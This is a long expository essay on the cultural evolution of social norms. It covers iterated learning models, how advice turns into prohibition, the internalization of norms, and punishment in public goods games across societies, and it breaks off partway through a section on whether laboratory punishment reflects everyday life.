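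An experiment with zebra finches shows that attraction can work quickly, although birdsong is very different from human values. A male finch that grows up without hearing an adult sing develops an abnormal song. In 2009, Olga Fehér and colleagues had young males learn from such birds, and later males learn from those. Each generation imitated its tutors but changed the song slightly, and within three to four generations it was close to the song of wild finches. The learners had never heard wild song, so they can't have copied it.

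The human evidence that Claidière and colleagues cite is harder to interpret. Where custom doesn't dictate where a portrait's sitter looks, portraits tend to shift over time towards a direct gaze. People are particularly sensitive to eyes that look straight at them, so the shift may be due to attraction. But painters could also have preferred to copy older portraits with a direct gaze, which would be ordinary content bias.

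### Where a chain of learners ends up

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out mathematically what happens when each person learns from someone who learned in the same way. They assumed that learners are Bayesian. Such a learner starts with a prior, which is how probable each hypothesis seems before any evidence, and then updates it by Bayes' rule:

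*P*(*h* | *d*) = *P*(*d* | *h*) *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*)

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *d* is what the learner observes, and *P*(*h* | *d*) is the learner's posterior belief in *h*. Griffiths and Kalish first considered learners who sample from their posterior, so a learner who is 70% confident in a hypothesis adopts it 70% of the time.

Their worked example has two languages, but the same numbers can describe two customs about shoes. Under the "always" rule, guests take off their shoes in every home. Under the "carpets" rule, they do so only in the half of homes that have carpets. Guests break their own rule 5% of the time. Each learner starts out 60% confident that the rule is "always", then watches one guest in one home.

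In a carpeted home, both rules require the same thing, so the learner's confidence in "always" stays at 60%. In an uncarpeted home, seeing a guest remove their shoes raises it to about 97%, and seeing a guest keep them on lowers it to about 7%. On average across these cases, a learner adopts "always" 76% of the time after watching an "always" person and 36% of the time after watching a "carpets" person.

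The table shows the probability that each learner in a chain adopts "always", depending on which rule the first person followed. The last two columns are for learners who adopt the likelier rule every time instead of sampling.

| Learner in chain | Sampling, from "always" | Sampling, from "carpets" | Likelier rule, from "always" | Likelier rule, from "carpets" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
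| 2 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With sampling, both chains end at 60%, which is the prior. By the fifth learner it hardly matters what the first person did. To see why, suppose that 60% of people already follow "always". Guests then behave, on average, exactly as learners expect before they have seen anything. Some observations push learners towards "always" and others towards "carpets", and the two effects cancel out:

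Σ *P*(*h* | *d*) *P*(*d*) = *P*(*h*), summing over everything a learner might observe

Any other mixture moves towards this one, because the first person's behaviour enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner. Showing each learner more guests makes learning more accurate and slows the change, but the chain still reaches the same mixture. The exception is when guests never make mistakes and the two rules never agree, because learners then always identify the rule correctly and the chain keeps whichever rule it began with.

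Learners who always adopt the likelier rule behave differently. Anyone who watches a guest in a carpeted home now adopts "always", because the evidence is uninformative and "always" was likelier to begin with. The chain ends with about 95% following "always", and would do so for any prior between 50% and 95%. A very slight leaning can therefore produce a nearly universal custom, so such a custom doesn't show that people are strongly disposed towards it. If the evidence were better, with carpets in only one home in ten, the chain would end with about 76% following "always".

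A prior includes everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, such as limits on memory and knowledge from other areas of life, so Griffiths and Kalish warn against reading it as human nature. *Model 16*, from the same tutorial as the simpler copying models, adds expectations that people acquired from their culture. So even if a custom converges on people's priors, those priors may differ between societies and change over time.

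The result also depends on everyone having the same prior, each learner learning from one person at a time, and everyone being equally likely to be a teacher. When learners draw on several people, the outcome depends on more than the prior. If sampling learners were twice as likely to watch a "carpets" person as an "always" person, the share following "always" would settle at about 49% instead of 60%. Attraction and biased copying can therefore both affect the end point.

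### Can a population remember what its members get wrong?

Dual-inheritance theorists reply that a population can inherit ideas accurately even when individuals copy them poorly. Henrich and Boyd modeled this in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (1998). They set out the argument with worked figures in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002).

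Suppose everyone in a population has variant A, and learners mistake A for B, or B for A, 20% of the time. If each learner copies one person, the share with A falls to 80% in the next generation, then 68%, then 61%, and eventually to half, where A is no more common than B. Now suppose each learner observes ten people and adopts whichever variant seems more common. Each impression is still wrong 20% of the time, but a majority of ten impressions is wrong only about 2% of the time. The share with A now settles at about 97%, because conformity corrects for individual errors.

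This works because the errors are random. The critics argued that people's errors lean in a particular direction, and the same arithmetic can test how much that matters. If learners mistake A for B 20% of the time but never mistake B for A, conformity still keeps A at about 97%. If they mistake A for B 40% of the time, the share with A falls from 100% to 73%, then 36%, then 3%. So conformity can resist a moderate bias towards B, but once a stronger bias has made B the majority, conformity speeds up the change.

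Henrich and Boyd also argue that strong attractors can make selection more important. They represent a belief about the moon as a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the moon is a conscious being with moods, and at 1 it is just a big rock. Views in between are hard to keep in mind, so learners shift towards the nearer end. In a simulation of 200 people, learners moved halfway to the nearer end, and people at 1 were only 5% more likely to be copied than people at 0. The population soon bunched at the two ends, and the small difference in copying then brought everyone to 1.

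Their other example is a norm of fairness. In Illinois, nearly all sharecropping contracts give the landowner either half or two thirds of the crop. Contracts hardly vary within a community, even though land quality varies widely. Simple ratios are easy to remember, which may explain why there are only two common deals. It doesn't explain why one community uses one deal and its neighbour the other, and copying seems a better explanation for that difference. The argument requires at least two attractors, because selection needs variants to act on, and it requires that learners rarely cross from one attractor to the other.

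Inaccurate copying can even help skills to improve. In another of their models, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount *α*, but copies vary, with a spread measured by *β*, and a few turn out better than the original. In a population of *N* learners, average skill rises if:

*β*(0.577 + ln *N*) > *α*

If *α* is five times *β*, this requires more than 83 learners. The result assumes that learners can tell who is best, which is plausible for arrow-making but much less so for values, where people may disagree about what counts as an improvement.

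### What would separate the two views

The two camps agree on more than their arguments suggest. Claidière and colleagues distinguish four kinds of explanation, each a special case of the one before:

- **Populational:** culture is a population of items of different types, and the frequencies of the types change.
- **Evolutionary:** the frequencies at one time depend largely on those at earlier times.
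- **Selectional:** items vary, pass on their features and differ in how much they reproduce.
- **Replicator:** items pass on their features by faithful copying.

Memetics requires a replicator account of culture. Dual-inheritance theorists and attraction theorists both reject this as a general account, but they accept populational and evolutionary accounts. They disagree about how often selection is the right explanation. Claidière and colleagues regard selection as one form of attraction, in which a type becomes common mainly because its own members produce more of the same type.

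A model with invented numbers shows how one pronunciation of "data" can spread because people often change what they hear instead of copying it. Each use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one, so neither has a selective advantage. But people who hear the Latin-sounding version often turn it into the English-sounding one, and rarely do the reverse. The English-sounding version ends up with 86% of uses, even if it starts with only one in a thousand.

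A graph of the English-sounding version becoming more common would look much the same if people had simply preferred to copy it. To tell selection from attraction, researchers need to know what each learner observed and then did. Experiments with transmission chains, in which each participant learns from the one before, can supply such records, but historical sources rarely do. Selection is at work if learners mostly reproduce what they observed and some variants have more learners, while attraction is at work if learners who observed different things all shift towards the same form. It also helps to start several groups with different customs. A single strong attractor should make the customs converge, whereas conformity should keep them different. Customs that stay different are harder to interpret, because each group may be near a different attractor.

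The question may have no general answer. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, argues that cultural cases resemble genetic inheritance to very different degrees, and regards this as a serious problem for a unified Darwinian theory of culture. Learning a single word can involve both copying and rebuilding. A child can imitate the sound of "dog", but nobody can show her its meaning directly, so she has to work out that it covers terriers and poodles but not cats.

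A child learning a norm can copy the behavior closely but has to infer the reason for it. She can see that guests take off their shoes, for example, but not whether they do it to keep the floor clean or to show respect. Two children who behave identically at home may have inferred different reasons, and the difference would show only in an unfamiliar case, such as a guest arriving in spotless new shoes.

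## How does a rule become something people want to follow?

A guest may take off her shoes to avoid a scolding or because she has noticed that everyone else is in socks, and her behaviour doesn't reveal which. The motive affects how long the norm will last, since some reasons for complying disappear once the host leaves the room.

### Four reasons to comply

People often follow norms because they fear sanctions, such as a fine, a scolding or the loss of a friend.

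*Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* contrasts rival theories with that of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who emphasizes expectations. In her theory, people prefer to follow a social norm only if they believe that others commonly follow it and think they should too. A driver may queue where a lane closes because other drivers queue and disapprove of pushing in. If she saw most of them pushing in, she might do so too. But Bicchieri thinks people follow moral norms whatever others do.

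People also follow rules to express their identity as members of a group. A football supporter wears the club scarf to show that he belongs, and if he changed clubs he would change scarves without thinking it had been wrong to wear the old one. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* notes that social identity research mostly treats compliance as a sign of commitment to the group rather than to what the norm requires.

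*Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (Gavrilets and Richerson, 2017) defines internalization as acting on a norm as an end in itself, rather than to reach other goals or avoid sanctions.

Gavrilets has also put several of these motives into one formula, which *Modelling social norms* sets out. Let *x* be the share of visits on which a guest removes her shoes. She chooses *x* to maximize:

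*u*(*x*) = *A*₀*π* − ½*A*₁(*x* − *y*)² − ½*A*₂(*x* − *ỹ*)² − ½*A*₃(*x* − *x̃*)² − ½*A*₄(*x* − *G*)²

*π* is her material payoff, *y* is what she thinks is right, *ỹ* is what she believes her peers think is right, *x̃* is what she believes her peers do, and *G* is what an authority wants. The *A*s are the weights she gives each of these. If her payoff is the same whatever she does, her best choice is the weighted average of the other four. A person who has fully internalized a norm gives nearly all the weight to *y*. The formula has no separate term for identity.

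In the same model, *y* shifts towards what the person does, what her peers do and what the authority wants. Suppose a guest sees no point in removing her shoes, so *y* starts at 0, but she complies because her hosts always insist and everyone else does it. If each visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap between *y* and 1, *y* reaches 0.65 after ten visits and 0.88 after twenty, by which time she is largely convinced. The one-tenth is invented, and real guests might come to resent their hosts instead.

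The obvious evidence for internalization is that people comply when nobody is watching. *How we learn social norms* adds that they keep complying even when those around them don't, which helps to rule out Bicchieri's conditional preferences. But habit can produce the same behaviour. The seemingly stronger evidence from anonymous laboratory games, in which many people give a stranger more money than they have to, is also open to doubt. Heyes (2023) points out in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that the experimenter is always watching, and participants may want to make a good impression.

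What people say about a norm is even weaker evidence that they have internalized it. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, found that children aged three to eight readily said that they should share equally, but did not do so until they were seven or eight. The younger children knew and endorsed the norm but had not internalized it. They correctly predicted that they would favour themselves, so they didn't simply lack the willpower to carry out a good intention.

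### From advice to prohibition

A rule has to exist before anyone can internalize it. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) tested whether a rule can arise by accident as people pass on practical advice. They proposed that two biases work together. Teachers like to be brief, so they tend to shorten "Don't eat the berries because they are poisonous" to "Don't eat the berries", and later teachers who never heard the reason can't restore it. Learners who hear only the command tend to infer that the act is forbidden, when it may merely be unwise.

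In their transmission-chain experiments, the first participants read about an island with two kinds of creature, Hibbles and Glerks. In one of five scenarios, they learned that purple berries are poisonous to Glerks. The others involved rivers, trees, bushes and caves. Each participant imagined being a Glerk parent and wrote down what they would tell their child about the island. They then rated statements such as "It is forbidden for Glerks to eat purple berries" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Each participant in the next generation read one of these messages, picked at random, instead of the original text, and did the same tasks.

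Study 1 produced 368 completed chains of four generations. Over the generations, bare commands became more common and reasons rarer. The average rating for "forbidden" rose from 3.48 among people who had only read the original text to 4.32 in the fourth generation, and the rating for "punished" rose from 3.21 to 3.82. Participants still thought the acts unsafe, though slightly less than before.

The direction of the change is clear, but the change is modest. On a scale with a midpoint of 3.5, the average participant moved from neutral to mild agreement that the act was forbidden, and barely past neutral on punishment.

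Four further studies, with 71 to 79 completed chains each, varied the starting text or the audience:

- **Dislike instead of danger (Study 2).** The text said only that Glerks find purple berries "icky". Ratings for "forbidden" rose by 0.64 a generation, compared with 0.24 in Study 1. Participants who received a bare command rated the act 1.25 points more forbidden than those who also received a reason. Many also came to believe that the berries were dangerous, with the average rating for "unsafe" rising from 2.68 in the first generation to 4.62 in the fourth.
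- **The wrong group (Study 3).** The berries were poisonous only to Hibbles, but the parent and child were still Glerks. The share of messages that simply told Glerks not to eat them grew from 9% to 44%.
- **A rule from the start (Study 4).** The text said that Glerks were "not allowed" to eat the berries. Agreement that this was forbidden declined slightly but was still 4.93 in the fourth generation. Some participants supplied a reason of their own, that the berries were unsafe.
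- **Teaching a newcomer (Study 5).** Participants taught another Glerk who had just moved to the island instead of a child. Ratings for "forbidden" and "punished" rose much as in Study 1, but ratings for "allowed" and "permitted" did not change reliably.

Partington and colleagues take Study 3 as a sign that norms can spread across group boundaries. The result may show only that the messages lost information, since a Glerk who reads "Don't eat the purple berries" cannot know that the warning concerned Hibbles. Across Studies 1 and 4, belief in a prohibition rose when the chain began with advice and fell a little when it began with a rule. This fits the mathematics of iterated learning, which predicts that both kinds of chain will reach the same end point, but four generations are too few to tell whether they would have met.

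All the participants were English-speaking adults in the United States. They could not see what happened to someone who ate a berry, and they could not question the teacher, though real children often ask "why?" Partington and colleagues tested only prohibitions, so it is unclear whether rules like "help people in need" could arise in the same way. They also did not test whether anyone would obey the new rule. The chains show how people can come to believe that a prohibition exists, which is an earlier step than wanting to respect it.

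### How readily children find rules

Young children infer rules from very little. In *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008), an experimenter taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. A puppet then asked to join in and made a move that broke the rules. In a control condition, the puppet made the same movement in a context where it wasn't a mistake. Three-year-olds, and to some extent two-year-olds, objected to the mistake in normative language, even though it did them no harm.

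In that experiment an adult had taught the rule. Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, tested children without any teaching. Three-year-olds saw an adult do something once, with nothing in the adult's words or manner to suggest it was the correct way. They still inferred a norm and objected when someone else acted differently. The researchers called the children "promiscuous normativists".

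Related expectations may appear much earlier. In *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) measured 11-month-olds' pupils, which widen in surprise. The infants showed surprise when others rejected an individual who had behaved like everyone else or welcomed one who had behaved differently.

*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* questions how much the puppet studies reveal about social norms, because the rules that define a game are different from social norms. Someone who moves a bishop sideways instead of diagonally has failed to play chess but hasn't wronged anybody. A child who corrects a puppet may similarly be explaining how the game is played, so her correction doesn't show that she understands obligations.

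Children become willing to follow a costly norm more slowly. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* reports that differences between societies in children's generosity start to grow at around seven to ten years of age. It also describes an experiment in which German children aged six to nine were more likely to share when told to do what they thought they should than when told to do what they wanted.

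Bailey House and colleagues compared eight societies in 2020. Adults' generosity varied with what others in their society judged to be right. Children's responsiveness to new norms developed similarly across the societies during middle childhood, at about the time their generosity began to differ between societies. This fits the idea that children everywhere become sensitive to norms in similar ways and then absorb different ones.

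### How culture changes what people find rewarding

Recognizing a norm doesn't explain wanting to follow it. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, argue that research on cultural evolution has neglected how people come to want this. They distinguish learning what leads to what (opening the fridge leads to chocolate) from learning what is worth having. Most theories of payoff-biased copying need only the first kind. For example, people copy a better arrow because it brings in more meat, which they already wanted.

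To show that someone values a thing for itself, a researcher has to remove the rewards it used to bring. Rigoli and Lennon describe an experiment in which rats saw a visual cue before receiving sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats ill, so that they no longer valued it. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue alone. The cue had become a goal in itself through a process psychologists call conditioned reinforcement.

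Something similar could happen with norms. Heyes gives the example of a Victorian child who stands whenever an adult enters the room and gets smiles and attention for it. After enough repetitions, the feeling of standing up at that moment becomes pleasant in itself, and the child no longer needs the smiles.

Rigoli and Lennon think people also acquire goals by watching others. Children can come to value a signal after seeing it precede another child's reward. They may even adopt a goal just because other people seem to pursue it. In one experiment, children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer, but the discs didn't improve their performance. After the children watched others receive discs, without seeing what those others had done to get them, the discs did improve their performance. The children may have come to value the discs for their own sake, or they may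 have thought the discs were useful for something.

The larger proposal is that a whole society's values change when changes in laws, technology or the economy reward different behaviour, which people gradually come to value. People who imitate the majority slow this change because most people still hold the old values. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that this delay keeps values from changing too abruptly and helps preserve cooperation.

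Rigoli and Lennon's historical examples are weaker than the laboratory evidence. After the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, labour was scarce and peasants had more bargaining power. Rigoli and Lennon cite the revolts that followed as evidence that peasants had come to value freedom. But the peasants may have always wanted freedom and only then had a realistic chance of getting it. In that case, their means had changed but not their values, and the theory relies on that distinction.

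### Why would anyone evolve to internalize norms?

People who care about a norm for its own sake will sometimes follow it even when it leaves them worse off, so we might expect natural selection to remove this tendency. Gavrilets and Richerson simulated groups whose members chose whether to join in collective work and whether to punish those who didn't. Some of the work was against nature, such as defence against predators, and some was competition with other groups. Individuals weighed their material payoff against the value of obeying the norm. The weight they gave to the norm could evolve, but only material payoffs affected reproduction.

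Internalization nevertheless evolved under a wide range of conditions. It evolved much more easily when the norm required punishing free riders than when it required only joining in. Most individuals internalized the norm to an intermediate degree. In some runs, a few would make any sacrifice for the group, and a few others were immune to norms.

An example with invented numbers shows one way that internalizing a norm could benefit a person. Suppose helping means giving up 1 unit, and a free rider who gets caught loses 3. If half of free riders get caught, they lose 1.5 on average, so helping is better. But someone who wrongly thinks the risk is only 20% expects to lose 0.6, so they free ride. A person who has internalized the norm helps without estimating the risk, and so avoids this mistake. When fewer than a third of free riders get caught, that person does worse than a free rider, so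 the advantage depends on other people punishing often enough.

*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes how partner choice could also lead people to internalize norms. If survival depends on sharing food, people do well to team up with someone who enjoys sharing, because such a person won't need watching. Those who have internalized the norm then get better partners. But motives are invisible and easy to fake, so people would need signals of sincerity that are hard for insincere people to produce.

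Gavrilets and Richerson's model takes the norm's content as given, and so does *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, which builds on it. Both can explain why people might come to care about a norm of cooperation, but not why the norm favours cooperation. The same capacity to internalize norms could lead people to internalize a useless or harmful one.

### Is the capacity itself innate?

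In 2006, the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that humans have an innate psychology for norms, though the norms themselves come from culture. One mechanism detects that a norm exists and works out what it requires. Another stores the rule and makes people want to obey it and punish those who don't. Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich argued in 2011 that this psychology coevolved with culture. In their account, once groups had norms, people who were quick to learn and follow them did better, so genes that helped people do this became more common.

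Sripada and Stich pointed out that norms exist in every society and matter a great deal, that children grasp them early, and that people follow them even when they have nothing to gain. Heyes replies that none of this shows that the machinery behind norms is innate. Societies with similar problems could each have invented norms using ordinary learning. Reading matters a great deal too, and nobody thinks humans evolved a mechanism for it. Children's early grasp of norms is evidence of innateness only if they have had too little opportunity to learn them, but parents constantly show approval and disapproval. People can also learn to enjoy complying, as the example of the Victorian child shows.

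In Heyes's account, norm-following begins with processes that humans share with many other animals, such as learning from reward and disliking surprises. Explicit thought about what people ought to do comes later, as children build it from more general reasoning abilities and conversation with others. This makes it a product of cultural evolution, or what Heyes calls a "cognitive gadget".

People confuse what is common with what is right, which supports this view. When researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group usually listened to one kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and some said that it wasn't allowed. A mechanism dedicated to detecting real prohibitions ought to make this mistake less often. Timing also differs between cultures. Children in China begin at about three to favour people they have seen helping others, while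 children in Germany begin at about five.

Heyes also reinterprets the puppet experiments, in which a three-year-old sees an adult move an object one way and then protests when a puppet moves it differently. Heyes suggests that the child finds the difference unexpected and unpleasant, and says "No!" or "must" because those words have stopped people before. If so, making the puppet's version equally familiar should reduce the protests, and rewarding children beforehand for doing the opposite of what adults do should make them protest when the puppet copies the adult. If children are applying a rule, neither change should affect their protests much. This is a good test, but Heyes proposed it without reporting any results.

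The philosopher Jonathan Birch accepts that explicit reasoning about norms is largely cultural. But in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology* (2023), he finds Heyes's account of the automatic processes too minimal and gives emotion a more central role.

Others object that if learning about norms was so useful for so long, selection should have made some of it innate. Heyes answers that this would have brought little benefit if children already learned it easily and reliably from others. She adds that even fear of snakes, a favourite example of innate learning, seems to depend on genes that draw attention to snakes, while people learn about them the same way they learn about flowers.

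Heyes seems right that the usual evidence doesn't establish an innate mechanism specifically for norms. The eight-society study fits her view somewhat less well, since we might expect a capacity that each culture has to build to develop less uniformly, but societies could also be teaching it in similar ways. Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations don't settle the question either. The weight that people give to a norm evolves in them, but a general hunger for approval, which Heyes allows may be partly genetic, could produce much the same effect.

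## How do societies enforce their norms?

People who have not internalized a norm may comply only if others give them an incentive. But confronting a neighbour who cheats takes effort and risks a quarrel, and if he stops, everyone benefits equally. It is therefore puzzling that people enforce norms at all.

### The public goods game

Economists study this puzzle with the public goods game. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used a typical version. Four anonymous players each receive 20 tokens, worth real money, and decide how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether or not they contributed. A player who contributes *g* tokens therefore earns:

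20 − *g* + 0.4 × (total contributed by all four)

Each contributed token earns 1.6 tokens for the group but only 0.4 for the contributor, so a player earns the most by keeping everything, whatever the others do. In a second version, players see what the others contributed and can punish them by spending 1 token to remove 3 from another player. The table shows what players earn in one round if each contributes all or nothing.

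| Players' choices | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 | – | 128 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |
| Three contribute, one free rides | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| The same, and all three contributors spend 2 tokens punishing the free rider | 22 | 26 | 92 |
| The same, but only two of the contributors punish | 22 (24 for the one who doesn't punish) | 32 | 100 |

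Without punishment, the free rider earns 44 tokens instead of the 32 he would get by contributing. Punishment by all three contributors reduces his earnings to 26, which is less than he would get by contributing. But it also reduces the group's total by 24 tokens. If he contributes from then on, the group gains 12 tokens a round, so it takes two rounds to make up the loss.

*Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2003) reports the best-known experiment. As Sigmund (2007) describes it, groups played six rounds without punishment and then six with it. Contributions fell during the first six rounds, then quickly rose to almost 100% once punishment was allowed. They rose even when players knew that they would never meet the same person twice, so a punisher could not gain from reforming a free rider. Fehr and Gächter called such punishment "altruistic" and attributed it to negative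 emotions towards free riders.

Punishment can raise contributions without necessarily leaving people better off, because it uses up money. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran the game with 7,100 online participants under 360 conditions, varying 14 features such as group size and whether players could chat. They scored each group's earnings on a scale where 0 is what it would get if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would get if everybody did. In the first set of games, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% but lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second, preregistered set, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that could be due to chance.

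The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the second set, punishment lowered the score by 44% in one setting and raised it by 29% in another. Whether players could chat was more than three times as important as any other feature for predicting how well groups did with punishment, and longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could chat. The price and severity of punishment hardly mattered. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that chat lets a group agree on what it expects and whom to punish, though they didn't test this. If they are right, punishment works best when it enforces a norm that people already share.

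### Who pays to punish?

The last row of the table shows the second-order problem. The contributor who doesn't punish earns 2 tokens more than those who do. The free rider is also punished less, and now earns as much as he would by contributing. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out, punishment is itself a public good, which people who cooperate but don't punish can exploit. If people gradually give up whatever earns them less, punishment should disappear first and cooperation soon after.

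The problem shrinks when free riders are rare. A contributor gives up tokens in every round, but a punisher spends tokens on punishment only when somebody free rides. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) based a model on this difference in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*. If somebody free rides once in twenty rounds, spending 2 tokens on punishment each time averages 0.1 tokens a round. A weak opposing force, such as competition between groups or a slight tendency to copy the majority, could then keep punishment common.

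Punishers may also benefit from their reputation, since people might hesitate to cheat someone known to retaliate. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) tested whether people punish to uphold group norms or to get more out of their own dealings. Wherever the two theories made different predictions, participants' behaviour matched the theory of personal gain. Henrich and Boyd note that private gains can raise punishment only to a modest frequency. But even modest punishment might produce a great deal of cooperation, as it did in simulations by Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*.

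Another solution is for punishers to coordinate. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which people punish collectively. They first signal that they are willing, and go ahead only if enough others are too, so nobody has to take on a free rider alone. Groups in the laboratory also find ways to organize punishment:

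- Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, found that groups tacitly left the job to their strongest member, even when that person lost money by it.
- Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let players hand their power to punish to someone else. Ordinary peer punishment failed to stop free riding in their game, but cooperation lasted when contributors who didn't want to punish empowered those who did.

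A group could also pay its punishers, but this can reduce cooperation. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when outsiders earned money by punishing, the people they punished contributed less to others afterwards. Alam and Rai argue that a punisher who profits no longer sends a clear message that the behaviour was wrong. Groups didn't anticipate this and chose to reward severe punishment that left them worse off.

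### Punishment can stabilize almost anything

The remaining solution is to punish people who fail to punish. Disturbingly, this can sustain any behavior, not only cooperation, as Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

Imagine a village where everyone must burn a tenth of their grain. The villagers punish anyone who refuses, and they also punish anyone who fails to take part in the punishing. Let *c* be what a person loses by obeying the rule, *k* what they lose by helping to punish, and *p* what they lose by being punished. In a village where everyone else follows the rule, a person does best to obey if:

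*p* > *c*

and to join in the punishing if:

*p* > *k*

If *c* is 10, *k* is 2 and *p* is 30 (invented values), both conditions hold, so no villager can gain by changing their behaviour alone. The rule is stable even though it makes everyone poorer. Neither condition includes the group's gain or loss from the rule, so the same reasoning applies to sharing meat and to burning grain.

The argument only concerns a rule that most people already follow. It also depends on people punishing those who don't punish, and whether they do is an empirical question. The argument doesn't explain how the rule became common, or why so many social norms seem useful. Some theorists think that competition between groups eliminates the worse norms.

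### Punishment in different societies

Until the 2000s, nearly all the experiments used university students in rich countries. For *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) ran three games with 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents, including foragers, herders, farmers and city dwellers. The stake was always a day's local wage, and each game was anonymous and played once.

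In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a stake, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. Overall, 56.5% of players would reject an offer of 10%, but the rate was below 15% in five societies, including the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Samburu of Kenya, and above 60% in four others.

The third-party punishment game tests whether people will punish on behalf of someone else. Suppose the first player has 100 and gives 10 to the second. A third player, who has 50, can pay 10 to take 30 from the first. About two thirds of third players were willing to punish someone who gave nothing. The share ranged from around 28% among the Hadza foragers of Tanzania and the Tsimane to over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya.

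In every population, people punished stingy offers more often than equal ones. Age, sex, education, income and wealth explained little of the difference between populations. Populations that punished more also tended to give more in the dictator game, where the second player can't refuse and nobody can punish. This fits the idea that punishment and generosity evolve together, but a comparison of fourteen populations can't show which came first, or whether something else causes both. In six of the populations, some people also rejected offers of more than half, so people don't punish only selfishness.

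*A universal human psychological response* (ASU News, 2020) describes a study of children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. The study found similarities in how children's third-party punishment develops and responds to social norms. The researchers saw this as evidence of a universal psychology of norms, though similar teaching across these societies could also explain it.

To study who gets punished, Herrmann and colleagues had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play the public goods game for ten rounds, with and without punishment. In some cities, students punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had about as harshly as they punished free riders. They call punishing such contributors "antisocial punishment". The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in six of the cities.

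| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment had no significant effect on contributions in five of the 16 cities. The more antisocial punishment there was, the less people contributed, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Revenge seems to be one cause of antisocial punishment. Players didn't know who had punished them but had reason to suspect high contributors, and in most cities players who had just been punished did more antisocial punishing in the next round. Some of it may have been well meant, since the definition includes a low contributor punishing another low contributor to make them give more.

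Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in those where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. This suggests that students brought norms from everyday life into the laboratory. But the 16 cities are in only 15 countries, which differ in many other ways, so the evidence for any particular cause is weak.

Token games don't capture how most people respond to a rude stranger. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people to rate responses to scenarios such as someone taking too much of a shared resource or listening to music on headphones at a funeral. The scale ran from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate). On average, doing nothing scored 2.67, an angry remark 2.61, gossip 2.40 and avoiding the person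 in future 2.02. Physical confrontation scored 1.80, but for a different set of scenarios.

In 31 of the 57 countries, people rated doing nothing as the most appropriate response. They found it less appropriate for worse violations, and most of the scenarios involved minor ones. Still, this result fits poorly with the theory that people punish those who fail to punish. Eriksson and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which people disapproved of non-punishers no more than of punishers, although in others they trusted punishers more.

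Countries that were more accepting of physical confrontation were also more accepting of ostracism, but less accepting of gossip. People in richer countries approved more of gossip and less of physical confrontation. The samples were not representative, and because the researchers standardized each person's ratings, approving of one response slightly lowered that person's scores for the others. Even so, it seems misleading to rank societies on a single scale from lenient to punitive.

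### Does anyone punish like this outside the laboratory?

When Henrich and colleagues published their results, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby warned against reading too much into anonymous games. He argued, as quoted in The Psychologist, that our ancestors lived in small groups where everybody knew each other, so natural selection could not have adapted them to punish strangers anonymously. People may act as if their reputations were at stake in the laboratory because their reputations are nearly always at stake in everyday life.

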